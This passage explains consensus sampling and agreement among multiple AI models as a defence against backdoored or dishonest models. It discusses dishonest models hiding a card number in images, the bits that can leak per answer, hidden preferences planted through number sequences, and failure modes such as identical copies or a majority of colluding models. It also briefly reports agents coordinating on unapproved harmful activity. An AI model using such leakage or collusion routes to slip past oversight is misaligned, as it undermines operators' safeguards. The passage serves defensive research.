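A slim majority of safe models can also take many rounds to produce an answer. Suppose 51 of the 100 models are safe, and 50 of those have an overlap of 0.5. The bound guarantees only about a 1% chance of an answer in each round. To be 99% sure of an answer, the operator needs about 470 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to about 470 times the safe models' risk.

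Setting s too high is dangerous. If the operator sets it to 20 when only ten models are safe, and the ninety dishonest models always return the same harmful answer, ten of the 20 lowest figures come from dishonest models. The procedure then accepts the harmful answer 56% of the times it comes up.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. For each of 30 requests, two sources were ordinary copies of the model and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its picture. A decoder with the key recovered the number from all 150 pictures that contained one. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

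This was an easy case, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third assigned no probability to any picture but its own. With only 30 requests, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

A second test used random 64-bit strings in which the dishonest source fixed certain positions to spell out a secret. The method suppressed long secrets much more than short ones. The theory predicts this because a safe source produces a one-bit secret by chance half the time, but a 16-bit secret only about once in 65,000 times.

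Some information can still leak, because a dishonest model can influence which of the safe models' possible answers the procedure accepts. Kalai and colleagues proved that each answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits this way, where R is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that is 2.3 bits, far less than the 67 bits of a card number. But this limit is per answer, so in the worst case the whole card number could leak over about 29 answers.

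### Why long answers rarely overlap

The main practical obstacle is that even safe models may almost never agree on a long answer. Suppose two of them write a text that involves 500 independent choices between two equally good wordings. One model picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other model picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap on any single choice is 0.8, but over the whole text it is less than 1 in 25,000. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They add that a good model may adapt to the style in which a text begins, which would increase the overlap.

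Low overlap between models is less of a problem for short answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree, and they may also overlap considerably on a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model write the final answer using short hints from large ones. The small model may be too weak to plant a subtle flaw, but the operator would then have to trust it.

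### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. It records every rejected answer. If all R rounds fail, it chooses from the answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose n − s highest probabilities have the largest sum, where n is the number of models.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and that the safe ones overlap to some extent. Its bound on risk has two parts:

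R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

Z is the chance that a single round returns an answer, and ρ is the chance that the final selection is harmful. The second part of the bound is small only if Z is large enough for ordinary consensus sampling to answer most of the time anyway. If Z is 0.001 and R is 100, the procedure reaches the final selection in about 90% of cases, and the bound then guarantees little. If 90 of 100 models are dishonest, the final selection would favour their answer because they supply the 90 highest probabilities.

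In the paper's experiments, the abstention rate fell from an average of 75.75% to zero, and the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.56% to 77.42%. By subtraction, the share answered by an unsafe model also rose, from about 12% to about 23%. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. They recorded which type of model each answer came from but did not measure whether the answer was harmful.

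Agreement can also help during training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate model on each supplier's data. They then use these models together to generate new training texts word by word, for example by taking the lowest probability that any model assigns to each possible next word and scaling the results to add up to 100%. A fresh model learns from these texts. In one test, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also taught a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles, through number sequences that never mentioned an animal. The method preserved the jokes and suppressed the preferences. Narang and colleagues assume that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than any single unwanted one, which would not hold if ninety dishonest suppliers shared an aim.

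### Copies of one model

Consensus sampling relies on the models being separate. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of them. But if the 100 agents are all instances of one model, they share its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so an attacker has to plant the backdoor only once. If the agents also have the same instructions, all 100 assign the same probability to every answer, so the two averages in the procedure are equal and the procedure accepts the first answer it draws, whether or not it is harmful.

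Instances of one model can still fail separately in other ways. A false document may reach only one agent, or an attacker may take over a single machine. So 100 instances may count as 100 independent agents for one kind of fault and as a single agent for another.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of agents, providers or model families in a group is a poor predictor of whether the group will fail together. It cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents involved refused.

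### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

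Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of c, the group is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 voters. At the same correlation, 100 models would be worth 2.5, and no number of models could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these questions were ambiguous even to people, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

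Averages over pairs of models can also hide failures shared by every model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on about 2%.

AI errors are also correlated in forecasting and programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 AI-written versions of a program on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shared failures were still rare, and 27 versions never failed.

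Models' errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder for all models. In tests where copies of one model played the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the joint errors to shared difficulty. Agreement can be good evidence when a task suits the models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition problems from MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions.

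### What mixing model families achieves

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may do little good. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of c, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a drop in correlation of about this size when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another method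 to read the same activity, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models may therefore matter more than choosing unrelated ones.

An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the operator can ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the error goes unnoticed.

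All these studies measured ordinary errors. Two models whose ordinary errors hardly correlate could still share a backdoor, for instance because both learned from the same poisoned data.

### Honest agents that approve the same bad change

Shared errors can also lead to the honest quorum problem that He and Yu describe, in which validators all follow the voting protocol but still approve an unsafe change. Adding more copies of one model does not reduce the risk from a flaw they all share, as with deVadoss and Artzt's copied modules.

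He and Yu therefore add two quantities to the usual number of dishonest agents, f. The first, e, is the largest number of honest agents likely to approve the same bad change. The second, u, is the largest number of honest agents likely to withhold a usable approval from a good one. For a group of N agents, the quorum must satisfy three conditions:

- It must exceed f + e, so that a bad change cannot pass.
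- It must exceed (N + f)/2, the usual condition for preventing conflicting decisions.
- It must be at most N − f − u, so that a good change can pass.

He and Yu give an example with invented numbers, in which one of seven validators may be dishonest. For seven copies of one model, they assume e is 5 and u is 2, so the quorum would have to be at least 7 and at most 4, which is impossible. For a mixed group, they assume e is 2 and u is 1, and a quorum of exactly 5 works. The operator would have to measure e and u for its own group.

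He and Yu also proved that no rule based on votes alone can guarantee that an approved change is valid, because the same votes could occur whether the change is good or bad. The operator needs something else, such as a reliable test, independent evidence or a measured limit on e. A few hundred test cases cannot establish that a failure is as rare as one in a million. An attacker may also choose cases unlike those in the test. To see how many validators approve flaws that nobody can detect, the operator would have to plant examples, and the result might not hold for other kinds of flaws.
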